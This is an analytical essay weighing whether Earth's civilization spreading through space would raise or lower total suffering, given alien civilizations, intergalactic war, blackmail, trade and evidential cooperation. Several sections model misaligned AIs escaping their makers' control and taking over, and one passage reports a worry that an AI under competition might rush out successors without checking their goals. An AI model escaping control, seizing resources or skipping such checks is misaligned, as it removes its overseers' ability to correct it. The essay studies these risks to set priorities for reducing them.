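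Cooperation might evolve in similar ways on many planets. Biologists have identified several routes to it, including helping relatives, returning favours, building a good reputation, and competition between groups. Riché thinks aliens may have analogues of all of these. They would also face problems familiar from economics, such as how to stop individuals from enjoying public goods without contributing, or how to trust someone acting on their behalf. Norms of fairness and honesty help with both. *Alien Axiology* makes the broader claim that limited resources, psychology and game theory push the values of all intelligent species in the same direction. It compares this to the eye, which has evolved independently more than a hundred times.

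Eyes have evolved independently many times because light behaves the same way everywhere and animals that can see it do better. Cooperation may evolve repeatedly for similar reasons, but it reliably benefits you only when the others can help or harm you. A simulated animal can't return a favour, damage anyone's reputation or refuse to work. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerless beings to vastly outnumber powerful ones if digital minds can be sentient, so most of the suffering would depend on how civilizations treat beings they don't need to cooperate with.

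DiGiovanni considers the possibility that impartial altruism is a by-product of cooperative instincts and rational reflection, in which case aliens would plausibly care about suffering about as much as humans do. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work suggests that impartial values depend heavily on culture, which would make them less certain to appear elsewhere. But the cultures that produce these values may result from economic forces that also operate on other planets.

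*What can we say about the cosmic host* gives reasons to doubt convergence in general: AIs developed under very different conditions may not arrive at similar policies, and even our ideas about rationality and motivation may be too human to apply to other minds. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* deliberately leaves out the arguments against similarity, so its list of contests shows how aliens might resemble us but doesn't establish that they do.

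Riché guesses that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity's. The figures are this close to 100% mostly because Riché thinks we can predict so little about how a civilization's founders affect its distant future that even real differences between founders should barely change our estimates. If we can't tell in advance which civilization would be crueler, *a* and *h* might be equal in expectation even if one civilization would turn out to be a hundred times as cruel as another.

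The figures also include happiness, so they can't be used to compare suffering alone. One civilization might create 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and another 18 units of happiness and 9 of suffering. Both have a net value of 9, but the second causes nine times as much suffering.

Complete ignorance implies that the expected suffering caused by aliens (*a*) and by humans' descendants (*h*) is equal only if we are equally ignorant about both. Suppose someone thinks that aliens are as likely to cause twice as much suffering as humans as they are to cause half as much. If *h* is known to be 1, *a* averages 1.25, but if *a* is known to be 1 instead, *h* averages 1.25. Even odds therefore don't settle the comparison unless we also know how much suffering is at stake when each side is worse.

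### Whether expansion selects for indifference

Some civilizations that decide to colonize space may claim far more galaxies than others. Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) argues that some values are better suited to expansion, so we should expect the largest civilizations to hold those values more often, all else equal. Civilizations that value spreading for its own sake will tend to outpace those that worry about polluting space.

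This selection can happen between civilizations, when those keener to expand take more territory, or within a single civilization as it spreads. Robin Hanson described selection within a civilization in 1998. If nobody owned the systems ahead, the colonists at the leading edge of a distant expansion would be those who valued whatever kept them at the edge. Buhler thinks selection within civilizations could be much stronger than selection between them, because many groups compete over many rounds. But it stops if a civilization fixes its values early, for instance by giving control to an AI whose goals don't change.

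Buhler argues that colonists who care about suffering are especially likely to be outcompeted. Those who care only about creating pleasure can expand as fast as possible, while those who also want to prevent suffering have to consider what their expansion might cause. One reply is that they could expand first and be careful later. Carl Shulman argued similarly in 2012 that colonists who want to create rich, happy lives would have almost as much reason to grab resources quickly as colonists who wanted only to expand, and could start creating those lives once they had secured the territory.

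Postponing their goals until after they expand works less well for colonists who want to prevent suffering. If they run their probes and factories with subroutines that suffer, the suffering begins with the expansion. They would also need to guard against changes in their own values, and some would doubt whether to expand at all. Buhler adds that they may feel more responsible for suffering they cause than for suffering they fail to prevent, which would make them slower to colonize even when other colonizers would cause more suffering.

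Selection between civilizations may still be weak if caution only delays expansion. By Finnveden's figures, a civilization that deliberated for a million years before leaving would lose about 0.02% of the volume it could reach, plus a thin strip of territory wherever it met a rival. A permanent loss of speed would matter much more, since travelling 10% more slowly reduces the volume by about 27%. One commenter on Buhler's thesis noted that if fast propulsion is easy, even slightly expansionist civilizations might spread at close to the speed of light, which would leave little for selection to act on.

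Another commenter thought that selection within civilizations was also fairly weak, since the people competing to control advanced AI today seem more power-seeking than average but not drastically so. Buhler replied that the relevant race is the one to expand into space, which hasn't started. A third commenter suggested that the answer depends on how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. Civilizations that refuse to use suffering subroutines will fall behind if every route requires them, but otherwise they can take a route that doesn't.

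Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic about selection. They cite an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that competition among agents who plan far ahead favours patience rather than selfishness, because patient altruists would gather power to achieve their goals and resist selfish rivals. Tomasik thinks the argument is valid, but notes that humane values have only mild control over the world today, so it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future. Caring about the long term also isn't the same as caring about suffering, since an AI with the goal of making paperclips could be extremely patient.

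If Buhler is right that expansion tends to select against concern for suffering, this would apply to both humans and aliens, so it is not a reason to prefer human colonists. Buhler concludes that humans and aliens who expand may end up about equally unconcerned, which undermines the claim that aliens would be worse.

Aligned AI, which *h* assumes, is an exception. If it preserved humans' considered values from the start, it would block selection within Earth's civilization. Aliens who did the same would also block it, but *a* includes civilizations whose values drifted as they spread. Selection could therefore raise *a* above *h*, provided humans' considered values included real concern for suffering and drift was common elsewhere.

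### AIs that escaped alien control

The aliens themselves may not be in charge. Let *m* be the share of alien-held resources under AIs that escaped their makers' control, *a_u* the suffering density under those AIs, and *a_c* the density under aliens who kept control. Then

*a* = (1 − *m*) × *a_c* + *m* × *a_u*

*m* is a share of resources, so it can differ from the share of civilizations that lose control. Soares's wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If all those AIs expanded, and each took as much territory as a civilization that kept control, *m* would be a third. If only half of them expanded, as Riché assumes for misaligned AI from Earth, *m* would be a fifth.

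The table shows *a* when aliens who keep control cause 1 unit.

| Share held by escaped AIs (*m*) | AIs cause no suffering | AIs cause 1 unit | AIs cause 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 0.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| A third | 0.67 | 1 | 4 |
| A half | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

In the last column, escaped AIs cause most of the suffering in alien territory. Will Aldred, commenting on Buhler's thesis, pointed out that such AIs would also weaken the effects of selection. Evolution, culture and the need to avoid self-destruction may all narrow the range of aliens' values, but a misaligned AI might have almost any values.

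A reasonable guess, therefore, is that *a_u* is about the same as *u*, the density for an unaligned AI from Earth. If an AI's goals have little to do with its makers' goals, it shouldn't matter much who the makers were. The guess is weaker for near misses, as Aldred's comment hints. An AI that absorbed most of its makers' values but got something important wrong might still fill space with minds like theirs, which for an AI from Earth would be minds like ours.

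It is unclear whether *u* is higher than *h*. DiGiovanni very tentatively found it plausible that unaligned AIs would cause slightly less suffering than humans. Tomasik thinks the unaligned AIs most likely to cause less suffering than a friendly AI are those whose goal is to minimize something, such as deaths or cases of cancer. An AI minimizing deaths would have a reason not to create anything that could die.

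### Soares's ranking

Soares has ranked several of these futures by value. The best is one guided by what humans would want on reflection, with the help of superintelligence. Next is one in which humans never build superintelligence, then one guided by a randomly chosen alien species acting on its own considered wishes, and last, one controlled by a random misaligned AI. Soares's rough guess is that the value drops by a large factor at each step.

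Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI because he thinks evolution is more likely than current AI training methods to produce minds that have something in common with ours. He thinks humans came to care about strangers through a particular combination of circumstances: our ancestors depended on more than their close relatives, they weren't clever enough to calculate exactly which favours would benefit them, and evolution didn't have time to narrow their concern again. Some aliens might have had a similar history, but an AI trained to do well at tasks probably wouldn't have.

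But Soares ranks futures by their overall value, which includes friendship, adventure and interesting cultures, not by how much suffering they contain. He ranks the misaligned AI last mainly because he expects it to produce a boring wasteland. He thinks there is about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of random superintelligent AIs would be conscious. If their tools and simulations were also unconscious, that future would contain almost no suffering, and someone who wanted only to minimize suffering would rank it first.

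Tomasik's worries about experiments and sentient robots are a reason to doubt that. Soares's estimate concerns the AIs themselves and doesn't rule out suffering in what they run. Still, the ranking can't support a claim that *u* is greater than *a_c* or that *a_c* is greater than *h*. Soares even suggests that overlap with human values makes aliens' futures more variable, because conscious aliens are the most likely source of both the best and the worst non-human futures. He expects the bad cases to be fairly rare and the average to be better than an empty universe, but for someone who prioritizes suffering, the good cases don't make up for the bad ones.

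### What one species can tell us

Buhler thinks research could improve on these guesses. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (2023) argues that we need to know what aliens value to judge whether colonization by humans would be better, and that finding out shouldn't be harder than modelling how aliens spread, which several people have already done. Buhler also mentions work on how aliens might evolve by the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum and by the psychologists Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller, who ask whether some psychological adaptations are universal, but none of them focuses on moral values.

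A commenter answered that the subject has no practical importance, because by the time a superintelligence descended from humans met any aliens, it would be far better at inferring what aliens are like. That is a good reason to put off planning the details of a first meeting, but it doesn't help people who have to decide before then how much to care whether Earth's civilization expands.

However, Buhler's comparison with models of how civilizations spread is too hopeful. The ages of stars, the date of humanity's appearance and the lack of visible alien civilizations provide some data for those models. But we have observed the values of only one civilization, our own, and a single example can't show how much civilizations vary or where in the range we fall. Knowing nothing else, we should think humanity equally likely to be more or less compassionate than the median civilization.

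Human history changes those odds only if we know how often other species do the same things. Suppose 80% of species in the callous half would invent factory farming, and 60% of those in the compassionate half. Learning that humans invented it then raises the chance that we are in the callous half from 50% to 57%. We have no way of measuring either percentage, and if the two were equal, the chance would stay at 50%.

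There is even less evidence about suffering density, because nobody has observed a civilization that has spread through space. Humanity is the only known example of a species that might found one. Anyone estimating *h* has to extrapolate from farms and laboratories on one planet to software running around billions of stars, possibly controlled by minds that no longer resemble humans. Estimating *a* requires the same kind of extrapolation, starting from alien civilizations that nobody has observed.

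The claims that useful tools might suffer under almost any colonizer and that powerless minds can't bargain for better treatment don't depend on humans being typical. Both suggest that *a* and *h* have a large component in common. Tomasik's assumption that aliens would be twice as bad is less robust, because it requires that humans would take much better care of such minds than the average expanding civilization would, and that this would outweigh any extra suffering from creating minds more like their own.

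## What happens when expanding civilizations meet

The calculations so far assume that the first civilization to reach a galaxy keeps it. If that assumption is wrong, civilizations that meet could fight over galaxies, threaten each other or trade, any of which would change the amount of suffering. Contact would also be common. Finnveden estimates that, on average, colonists from Earth would find about 95% of the space they could reach already taken, and that other civilizations would later reach 64% of the rest.

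### When war would pay

Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side has reached the limits of technology and can use the energy of its whole galaxy. The attacker has three kinds of weapon:

- *Lasers.* Installations around every star, firing together, could put about 10^35 watts on a region a few hundred kilometres across. That would blow Earth apart in about a millisecond, without warning. But the attacker sees its targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars will be where the attacker expects them, while a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere.
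- *Fast projectiles.* An object travelling at 90% of light speed can steer towards a moving target. However, a defender who sees the launch has over 250,000 years to respond, and only has to nudge the projectile off course.
- *Invasion fleets.* Ships have to carry the fuel they need for slowing down, and the defender would see them braking for thousands of years. They would then face an enemy with a galaxy's worth of industry close at hand.

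Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage, so conquering a galaxy would usually take more resources than the galaxy would provide. Rob Wiblin, presenting this analysis for the careers organization 80,000 Hours in 2026, infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Even a paperclip maximizer would end up with more paperclips by staying home than by invading its neighbours. If this is right, the first-arrival rule is a good approximation. It becomes more accurate with distance, because the attacker's information is older and its supply lines are longer.

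Millidge allows two exceptions. An attacker might hate the defender enough to attack at a loss, or the defender might be young and unprepared. The second exception matters for models of expansion because every colony starts out young. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like ours, so colonists would need at least that long to spread through one. During that time they might still depend on a few sites that are easy to attack. The first-arrival rule is therefore least reliable at the frontier, where civilizations meet.

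The philosopher Émile Torres expects most civilizations to attack their neighbours for fear of being attacked first. Anders Sandberg has suggested that technology might instead allow a perfect scorched-earth strategy, in which a losing defender destroys all the resources the attacker wants. A civilization that expected this would have no reason to attack. If a defender carried out the threat, a classical utilitarian would regret the loss of all the good lives those resources could have supported. Someone who wants to minimize suffering would have to weigh the suffering in the defender's last days against the billions of years afterwards in which nobody suffers there.

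Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk ends with a simple model of war. All the expanding civilizations in a region fight for the whole of it, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the space it holds. The winner gets all the space it could have reached alone, and the losers get nothing. If four civilizations each hold a quarter of the region, and any of them could have reached 60% of it alone, war reduces what each can expect from 25% to 15%. Cook concludes that total utilitarians who think such wars are likely enough should act as if there were no other expanding civilizations, because their decisions matter less in universes where war wastes so much space. But in this example war also leaves 40% of the region empty, so it increases suffering only if the fighting causes more suffering than colonists would have caused there.

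### What fighting does to the break-even condition

Conquest weakens the case for expansion as the lesser harm, because aliens may end up with galaxies that Earth claims. In Tomasik's first example (0.5 units of suffering from Earth's colonists, 1 from aliens), expansion prevents 0.14 units if the replacement share is 64%. But if aliens who arrive later always conquer the colonists, expansion leads to 0.82 units instead of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.64 from staying at home. Expansion remains the lesser harm only if the aliens' chance of conquest is below about 44%. Millidge's analysis suggests that the chance is well below that for galaxies that colonists settled long before the aliens arrive.

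The suffering caused by the fighting itself counts against expansion only if the fighting wouldn't have happened otherwise. Aliens would also meet one another if Earth's colonists stayed home. Finnveden therefore measured the space that both Earth and others would reach, but only one civilization would have reached if Earth hadn't existed. This is about 1.7% of the space Earth could reach. Nearly everywhere else that Earth's colonists would meet someone, at least two other civilizations would have met anyway.

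The 1.7% is small compared with everything Earth could reach, but it is 36% as large as the space Earth's colonists would reach first. In the example, each unit of resources claimed prevents 0.14 units of suffering and creates 0.36 units of newly contested space. War would cancel the benefit if it caused about 0.39 units of suffering per unit of that space, or about 40% as much as ordinary alien colonization. This assumes that a third party doesn't make existing conflicts worse, which is optimistic if Earth's colonists took one side.

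### Threats, simulations and goal drift

Civilizations might cause more suffering by threatening and preparing for war than by fighting. A civilization that didn't care about suffering could threaten to create an enormous amount of it unless a compassionate neighbour handed over some galaxies. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note in a footnote that such blackmail is a risk, especially where altruistic and indifferent agents coexist. They expect blackmail to use few resources, since uncooperative acts are bad for everyone.

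Even a small share of a civilization's resources could produce a lot of suffering if it went into minds built to suffer. If such minds suffered 1,000 times as much per unit of resources as the rest of the civilization, devoting 0.1% of its resources to them would roughly double its total suffering.

A threat works only on someone who cares about the outcome and might give in, so the obvious defence is to commit to refusing and make that known. But the other side can also commit to carrying out its threats. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* lists such commitment races among the ways an AI could go wrong early on. Committing first may win a better deal, but if both sides commit, both may be worse off. Distance makes this harder to avoid, because two civilizations a million light-years apart could each make an irrevocable commitment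 long before hearing about the other's.

Preparation could cause suffering even if nobody fights. The simulated battles that Tomasik worries about would be part of planning. Today's game-playing programs often choose a move by playing out many possible continuations, and a military AI might do the same with whole campaigns. Cook adds that civilizations may simulate the histories of others to learn how the neighbours they eventually meet are likely to behave. These simulations would take very little of a large civilization's resources. Nick Bostrom estimates that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, could run 10^29 human lives per second. A civilization of that size could simulate as many lives as there have been humans by using less than 10^-17 of its resources for one second.

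A civilization that expected to be alone would have much less reason to do this, so the prospect of contact could raise all three suffering densities, *h*, *u* and *a*. A strong defensive advantage wouldn't remove the motive, because defenders would still want to know what they might face.

Competition could also change who is in control. Caspar Oesterheld suggested that it might lead an AI to rush out successors without checking their goals. If an aligned civilization's successors had a 10% chance of becoming as bad as an unaligned AI, *h* would rise from 0.5 to 0.55 under Tomasik's densities.

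Millidge's point about young civilizations gives an AI some reason to hurry, but the AI would probably have plenty of time. Even in Cook's crowded world, the chance that light from an expanding civilization reaches Earth in the next hundred years is only about one in twenty million. Colonists travelling at 80% of light speed from a billion light-years away would arrive about 250 million years after the light from their departure, ignoring the expansion of space. Spending a thousand years checking a successor's goals would reduce the reachable volume by only about 0.00002%. So Oesterheld's worry seems more serious for an AI that overestimates the urgency, or for colonies that have already met a rival, than for an AI that is just leaving Earth.

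### Paying for less suffering

Trade could reduce suffering in galaxies that Earth's colonists never control. Finnveden gives the example of a civilization that experiments on minds and doesn't care whether they suffer. Its neighbours could pay it to use the future equivalent of anaesthesia, and both sides would be better off.

Suppose that aliens could halve the suffering of their tools by using 5% of their resources to redesign them, but don't because they don't care about suffering. Earth holds 5 galaxies and aliens hold 95, causing 1 unit of suffering in each. If Earth's colonists used a tenth of their resources to compensate aliens for the redesign, aliens could adopt it in about ten galaxies, which would prevent 5 units of suffering. Claiming their own 5 galaxies prevents only 0.7 units in Tomasik's first example, because aliens would have taken just 64% of that space. The figures for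 the redesign are invented, but they show that a small compassionate civilization could do more good by influencing its neighbours than by keeping them out.

Colonists could send payment as power instead of shipping goods, since Millidge estimates that with wide enough transmitters, about 99.9% of the energy in a laser beam could cross the space between galaxies. They could also send useful knowledge or give up a disputed border. Tomasik expects that two civilizations could gain from trade whenever each values extra control less the more it already has. He also thinks aliens might agree to some improvements that take few resources once both sides understood the situation better, though he considers it speculative that they could be asked to design their subroutines more humanely.

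It would be hard to check whether the aliens had kept their side of the bargain. According to Millidge, a set of telescopes spread over about 100 times the distance from Earth to the Sun could make out an object one kilometre across in Andromeda. But it couldn't show whether the computers inside were running minds in pain. The other party would need inspectors on site, or proof that the aliens couldn't fake.

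Trade can also easily become blackmail. If aliens learn that their neighbours will give them resources to end suffering, they have a reason to create more of it, or to exaggerate how much they were going to create. Such deals help only if they reduce suffering below what the aliens would have caused had nobody been willing to trade.

Cook's report models trade for an average utilitarian, who wants to raise average welfare. In the model, a civilization can give up some of its resources in return for a multiple of the welfare it could have produced with them. On one assumption about the range of possible deals, trades that return more welfare than the civilization gives up are available in 37% of the space other civilizations hold, and trades that return at least twice as much are available in 14%. On a more generous assumption, the figures are 90% and 82%. Average utilitarians usually have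 reason to act as if Earth's civilization were alone, but Cook finds that they should act as if it had neighbours if they expect good enough trades. By the same reasoning, someone who expected to achieve large reductions in suffering through trade would give more weight to crowded universes.

### Who would be the better neighbour

An unaligned AI could be a good trading partner. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that two agents with no concern for each other may still cooperate, because war uses up resources. An AI that only wanted paperclips would trade its neighbours almost anything for enough metal. But it wouldn't give up any resources to reduce their suffering, so Earth's colonists would prevent the 5 units of suffering that they could through trade only if they cared about it. Compassionate aliens might offer the AI resources in exchange for treating its own tools better, which would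 lower *u*.

An aligned civilization would be more exposed to threats than an AI that is indifferent to suffering, since nobody gains anything by threatening such an AI with creating suffering. This is uncomfortable for people who want future civilizations to care more about suffering, because a blackmailer would exploit that concern. But it is probably not a good reason to prefer indifferent colonists, because an aligned civilization would have time to work out how to respond to threats before it met anyone, and an indifferent AI might itself threaten others.

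An AI could also be a dangerous neighbour because of traits other than indifference. Finnveden mentions spite and an unwillingness to compromise. A spiteful AI would value its neighbours' losses, so Millidge's economic argument against attacking wouldn't apply to it. A commenter on Riché's post *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming* observes that if alien civilizations would do about as well as ours, the important thing is to avoid creating something hostile to them. Aligned civilizations could have such traits too, and might invade a neighbouring galaxy on moral grounds if they found it full of suffering. Wiblin notes that an attacker who wants to stop another civilization from doing something could probably do so with far fewer resources by negotiating.

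Newly expanding civilizations might have little choice about how to behave. Bostrom argues in *AI creation and the cosmic host* that human civilization is probably not alone, and that the preferences and agreements of far more powerful beings may prevail on the largest scale. If such agreements already restrained warfare, an unaligned AI from Earth might be no more dangerous to its neighbours than an aligned civilization. Millidge notes that a war between galaxies would be visible to the rest of the universe and might provoke others to intervene, though they would take millions of years to arrive.

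Contact therefore changes the comparison between aligned and unaligned futures, which aliens don't affect if every civilization stays in its own galaxies. In the example with 5 galaxies, alignment prevents 2.5 units of suffering within Earth's territory, and trade could prevent another 5 outside it. A small chance of a very successful blackmailer could cancel both benefits. Nobody knows how likely such a blackmailer is, so although aligned colonists would probably bargain for better outcomes, it is hard to be confident that contact strengthens the case for them.

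### Rescuing those who already suffer

Expansion might also let Earth's colonists relieve suffering they didn't cause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that about 5% of the resources colonists spend on altruistic aims and their opposites would go to relieving such suffering, twice the share that would go to creating new suffering. Using DiGiovanni's lower ratio of altruism to its opposite reverses this result.

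Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider much more than animals on other planets. They also mention that fundamental physics might have some kind of experience, or that we might live in a simulation and be able to affect what lies outside it, and they expect most of the value to come from discoveries nobody has thought of yet. Whether people would respond well to such discoveries is hard to predict. Tomasik takes suffering in physics seriously, but he expects that future generations, even if they cared about it too, would be more likely to make physics livelier, which he thinks he would oppose.

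The estimate leaves out other civilizations. If aliens would later reach the same planets and relieve as much suffering there, only relief on planets that nobody else would have reached counts fully in favour of Earth's expansion. With *s* at 64%, that reduces the 5% to 1.8%, plus something for helping sooner. Aliens might end the suffering of wild animals unintentionally, by dismantling planets for materials. If aliens would relieve none of the suffering, the full 5% counts.

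Most of the suffering that Earth's colonists encountered might be in territory that other civilizations already held. To relieve it, the colonists would need either the owners' consent or the means to defeat them. If Millidge is right about defence, force would rarely work, and the resulting war could cause more suffering. The colonists would then have to rely mostly on the kind of trade described above, and how much suffering they could relieve would depend on what they could offer in return. Relieving suffering could take far fewer resources where no civilization stood in the way, although Tomasik thinks it is easier to send out capsules that start life than probes that can find and relieve suffering.

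### Cooperation without contact

Civilizations too far apart to ever exchange a signal might still have a reason to help each other. This idea is called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL). Oesterheld introduced it in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality".

Imagine a vast universe in which half of all civilizations care only about reducing suffering and half care only about wilderness. Each can complete a project worth 1 unit by its own standards or one worth 4 units by the other group's standards. For every civilization that shares its values, each group gets 1 unit if all civilizations choose their own project and 4 if they all choose the one that helps the other group. No civilization can affect what the others do. But if they all reason in similar ways, a civilization that decides to help the other group should expect many members of that group to do the same.

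This depends on several premises. Many civilizations must face similar decisions, and they must care about what happens far beyond their own region, which Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* calls having universe-wide values. They must also accept, as in evidential decision theory, that a choice can be worth making because of what it indicates about others' choices. A causal decision theorist would choose the project worth 1 unit. Finally, they need some idea of what the others want. *Implications of ECL* offers only basic guesses about aliens, such as that they would prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbours to aggressive ones.

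The main objection is that our decisions may be evidence mostly about people who share our values. If a suffering-focused civilization helps the wilderness group, its choice may mostly be evidence that other suffering-focused civilizations will do the same, which does not reduce suffering. In the example, cooperation is worthwhile only if the decision provides at least a quarter as much evidence about the other group as about one's own. The usual reply is that the argument for cooperating is the same whatever one's values are, so people who find it persuasive should be in both groups. Finnveden is unsure, but thinks a decision provides at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values. At 10%, the other project would have to be worth at least 10 units for cooperation to be worthwhile.

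Finnveden also calculates how much ECL should increase our concern for distant civilizations. Let *f* be the average overlap between our values and theirs, so that without ECL we would value a benefit to a random civilization at *f* times an equal benefit to our own values. Let *c* be how strongly our decisions correlate with those of civilizations that don't share our values, relative to those that do. ECL then multiplies our concern by

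1 + *c* × (1 − *f*)/*f*

Finnveden guesses that *f* is about 18% and *c* about a third, which gives a factor of 2.5. A benefit to a random civilization then counts for about 45% as much as a benefit to our own values, instead of 18%.

| Average overlap in values (*f*) | Factor if *c* is a third | Resulting weight on a random civilization |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 67% |
| 18% | 2.5 | 45% |
| 5% | 7.3 | 37% |

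People who already care a lot about alien values have little reason to change their minds, but those who hardly care have reason to care much more. Finnveden calls the inputs terrible and suspects the factor is between 1.5 and 10.

ECL gives us a reason to object when an unaligned AI from Earth takes galaxies that aliens would have used, even if we don't value what the aliens would have done there. Other civilizations decide how hard to try to keep their own AIs from taking space that beings with our values could use. If we take such losses seriously, that is evidence that they do too. *Implications of ECL* describes a civilization that accepts a very slightly higher total risk of catastrophe to make extinction more likely than an AI takeover, because extinction leaves its neighbours space that an AI would have taken.

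This is a concession for someone who wants only to minimize suffering, because the aliens' loss then counts even against an AI that fills space with unconscious machinery. How much it should count depends on how many distant civilizations would know that others want them to cause less suffering, and would make a comparable concession by doing so.

Unaligned AIs also have goals, and some may reason in the same way. *Implications of ECL* considers cooperation with them more speculative, because their minds and the decisions they face probably resemble ours less than those of evolved aliens do. If our choices were as much evidence about the choices of distant AIs as about those of distant aliens, we would have a similar reason to care about what an unaligned AI wanted to do with the galaxies. Aligned colonists also take space that aliens would have reached later, so ECL counts against their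 expansion there too, unless they leave the aliens some of that space or give them something they want in return.

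## Which work the argument favours

People who want to improve the long-term future can try to stop pandemics, wars and other disasters from killing everyone, or stop an unaligned AI from taking over. They can also take Earth's expansion as given and try to make it better, whoever runs it. Replacement by other civilizations mostly affects the value of preventing extinction, because it changes what happens to the galaxies if nobody from Earth claims them.

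In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate about whether it is better, at the margin, to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. William MacAskill warned in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the first day, that the word "extinction" would confuse people. The debate defined it as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilization wouldn't count as extinction, so most work on AI alignment fell under improving the future. "Preventing extinction" has the same narrow meaning below.

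Suppose someone could replace one outcome with another for certain. Preventing a takeover would then reduce suffering per unit of resources by *u* − *h*, and preventing extinction would reduce it by *s* × *a* − *e*, where *e* is the average suffering density of an expansion from Earth. Improving the expansion would reduce it by the amount that *h* or *u* falls. If an unaligned AI would claim the same galaxies as an aligned civilization, only the expression for extinction contains *s*.

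### If happiness counts

Finnveden's multiples for the value of expansion apply equally to preventing extinction. They are 36% if aliens would do as much good as us and 164% if they would do as much harm as we would do good. If aliens would do half as much good as us, the multiple is about 70%. Work that improves what Earth's colonists do keeps its full value in all three cases.

A respondent to *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* used these results to compare AI takeover with extinction. The respondent assumed that space run by a certain misaligned AI is worth no more than empty space, that aliens are as good as humans, and that whoever arrives first keeps the territory. Under these assumptions, an AI takeover loses all the value of the space humans would have settled, while extinction loses only the value of the roughly 30% that would stay empty. Preventing the takeover is therefore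 about three times as valuable as preventing extinction.

The respondent noted that the factor falls if aliens are worse than humans or the AI does some good, and rises if the AI does harm. The table shows that the factor can change a lot for a share of 64%.

| Assumption changed | Value of preventing takeover, relative to preventing extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Aliens are half as good as humans | 1.5 |
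| The AI is half as good as humans | 1.4 |
| The AI does as much harm as humans do good | 5.6 |
| Aliens do as much harm as humans do good | 0.6 |
| The AI claims only half the space, and aliens take 64% of the rest | 1.9 |

The comparison also assumes that people who escape extinction will keep control of their AI. If they have a 50% chance of losing it, their survival is worth only 0.5 on average. Aliens who always kept control would produce 0.64 if humans went extinct, so even a classical utilitarian would have to conclude that preventing extinction does harm. I think that is too strong a conclusion to draw from an assumption that aliens are better than humans at aligning AI. If aliens lose control as often as we do, preventing extinction is worth 0.18, and preventing a takeover is worth 5.6 times as much.

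### If only suffering counts

The next table uses Tomasik's densities for humans and aliens (*h* = 0.5 and *a* = 1) and a share of 64%. Positive numbers are reductions in suffering.

| Suffering density under an unaligned AI (*u*) | Preventing takeover | Preventing extinction, if survivors keep control | Preventing extinction, if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
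| 2 | 1.5 | 0.14 | −0.61 |

In the middle row, preventing a takeover is 3.6 times as valuable as preventing extinction if survivors are sure to keep control. This is close to the respondent's factor of three, but only by coincidence, because the 3.6 figure depends on Tomasik's assumption that aliens would cause twice as much suffering as humans.

Whether the work reduces or increases suffering matters more than the ratio. If an unaligned AI would cause only 0.3 units of suffering, that would be less than humans or aliens would cause. Preventing a takeover would then increase suffering, and a chance of losing control would make human survival more attractive by this measure. If *u* is 2, preventing extinction increases suffering once the chance of losing control exceeds about 9%.

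The last column assumes that aliens cause 1 unit whatever happens to their own AI. If they also lose control half the time, and their AIs are like ours, the column's figures become 0.02, −0.11 and −0.29. Preventing extinction then makes little difference in the top row and less difference than before in the bottom row. The figures for preventing a takeover don't change.

Of the three aims, only improving the expansion reduces suffering in every row. With *q* at 0.5, cutting *h* by a tenth prevents 0.025 units on average. Lowering the chance of a takeover by five percentage points prevents the same amount if *u* is 1. Cutting *u* by a tenth prevents twice as much as cutting *h* by a tenth if *u* is 1, and four times as much if *u* is 2. So someone who expects unaligned AI to cause an especially large amount of suffering has a strong reason to work on reducing that amount, even if nobody finds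 out how to align it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* reaches a similar ranking without these numbers. It argues that, from a suffering-focused perspective, we should address risks of astronomical suffering before risks of extinction, because making a future more likely often doesn't robustly make it better.

### How likely the risks are and how much work can change

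The figures so far compare outcomes, but most work changes the probability of an outcome only slightly. In the 2025 symposium, a participant who posts as finm put the chance of extinction this century, in the narrow sense, at much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return, such as a disaster that kills humans and most other mammals and after which no technological species evolves again, at 1–5%.

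Suppose the risk of extinction is 2%, the risk of an AI takeover is 20%, and the same effort could reduce either risk by a tenth. If extinction and takeover were equally bad, working on takeover would be ten times as valuable, because takeover is ten times as likely. On the respondent's assumptions, replacement by other civilizations raises this to about 28 times. That is a further factor of about 2.8, so the difference in risk contributes more to the gap than replacement does.

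Improving the expansion may be harder than it looks. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in the symposium that extinction is permanent, while improvements to values and institutions tend to fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. AI could enforce the same institutions indefinitely, or whoever settles a star system first could hold it against later arrivals. Both routes might preserve bad values as easily as good ones, which is a reason to start this work early.

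MacAskill also expects this work to stay neglected. The US government's usual estimate of what citizens would pay to reduce their risk of death implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. A participant objected that the government uses this estimate for far smaller trade-offs and that we can't extrapolate it to extinction. But governments have some motive to stop pandemics, and hardly any to ensure that a misaligned AI treats its tools well.

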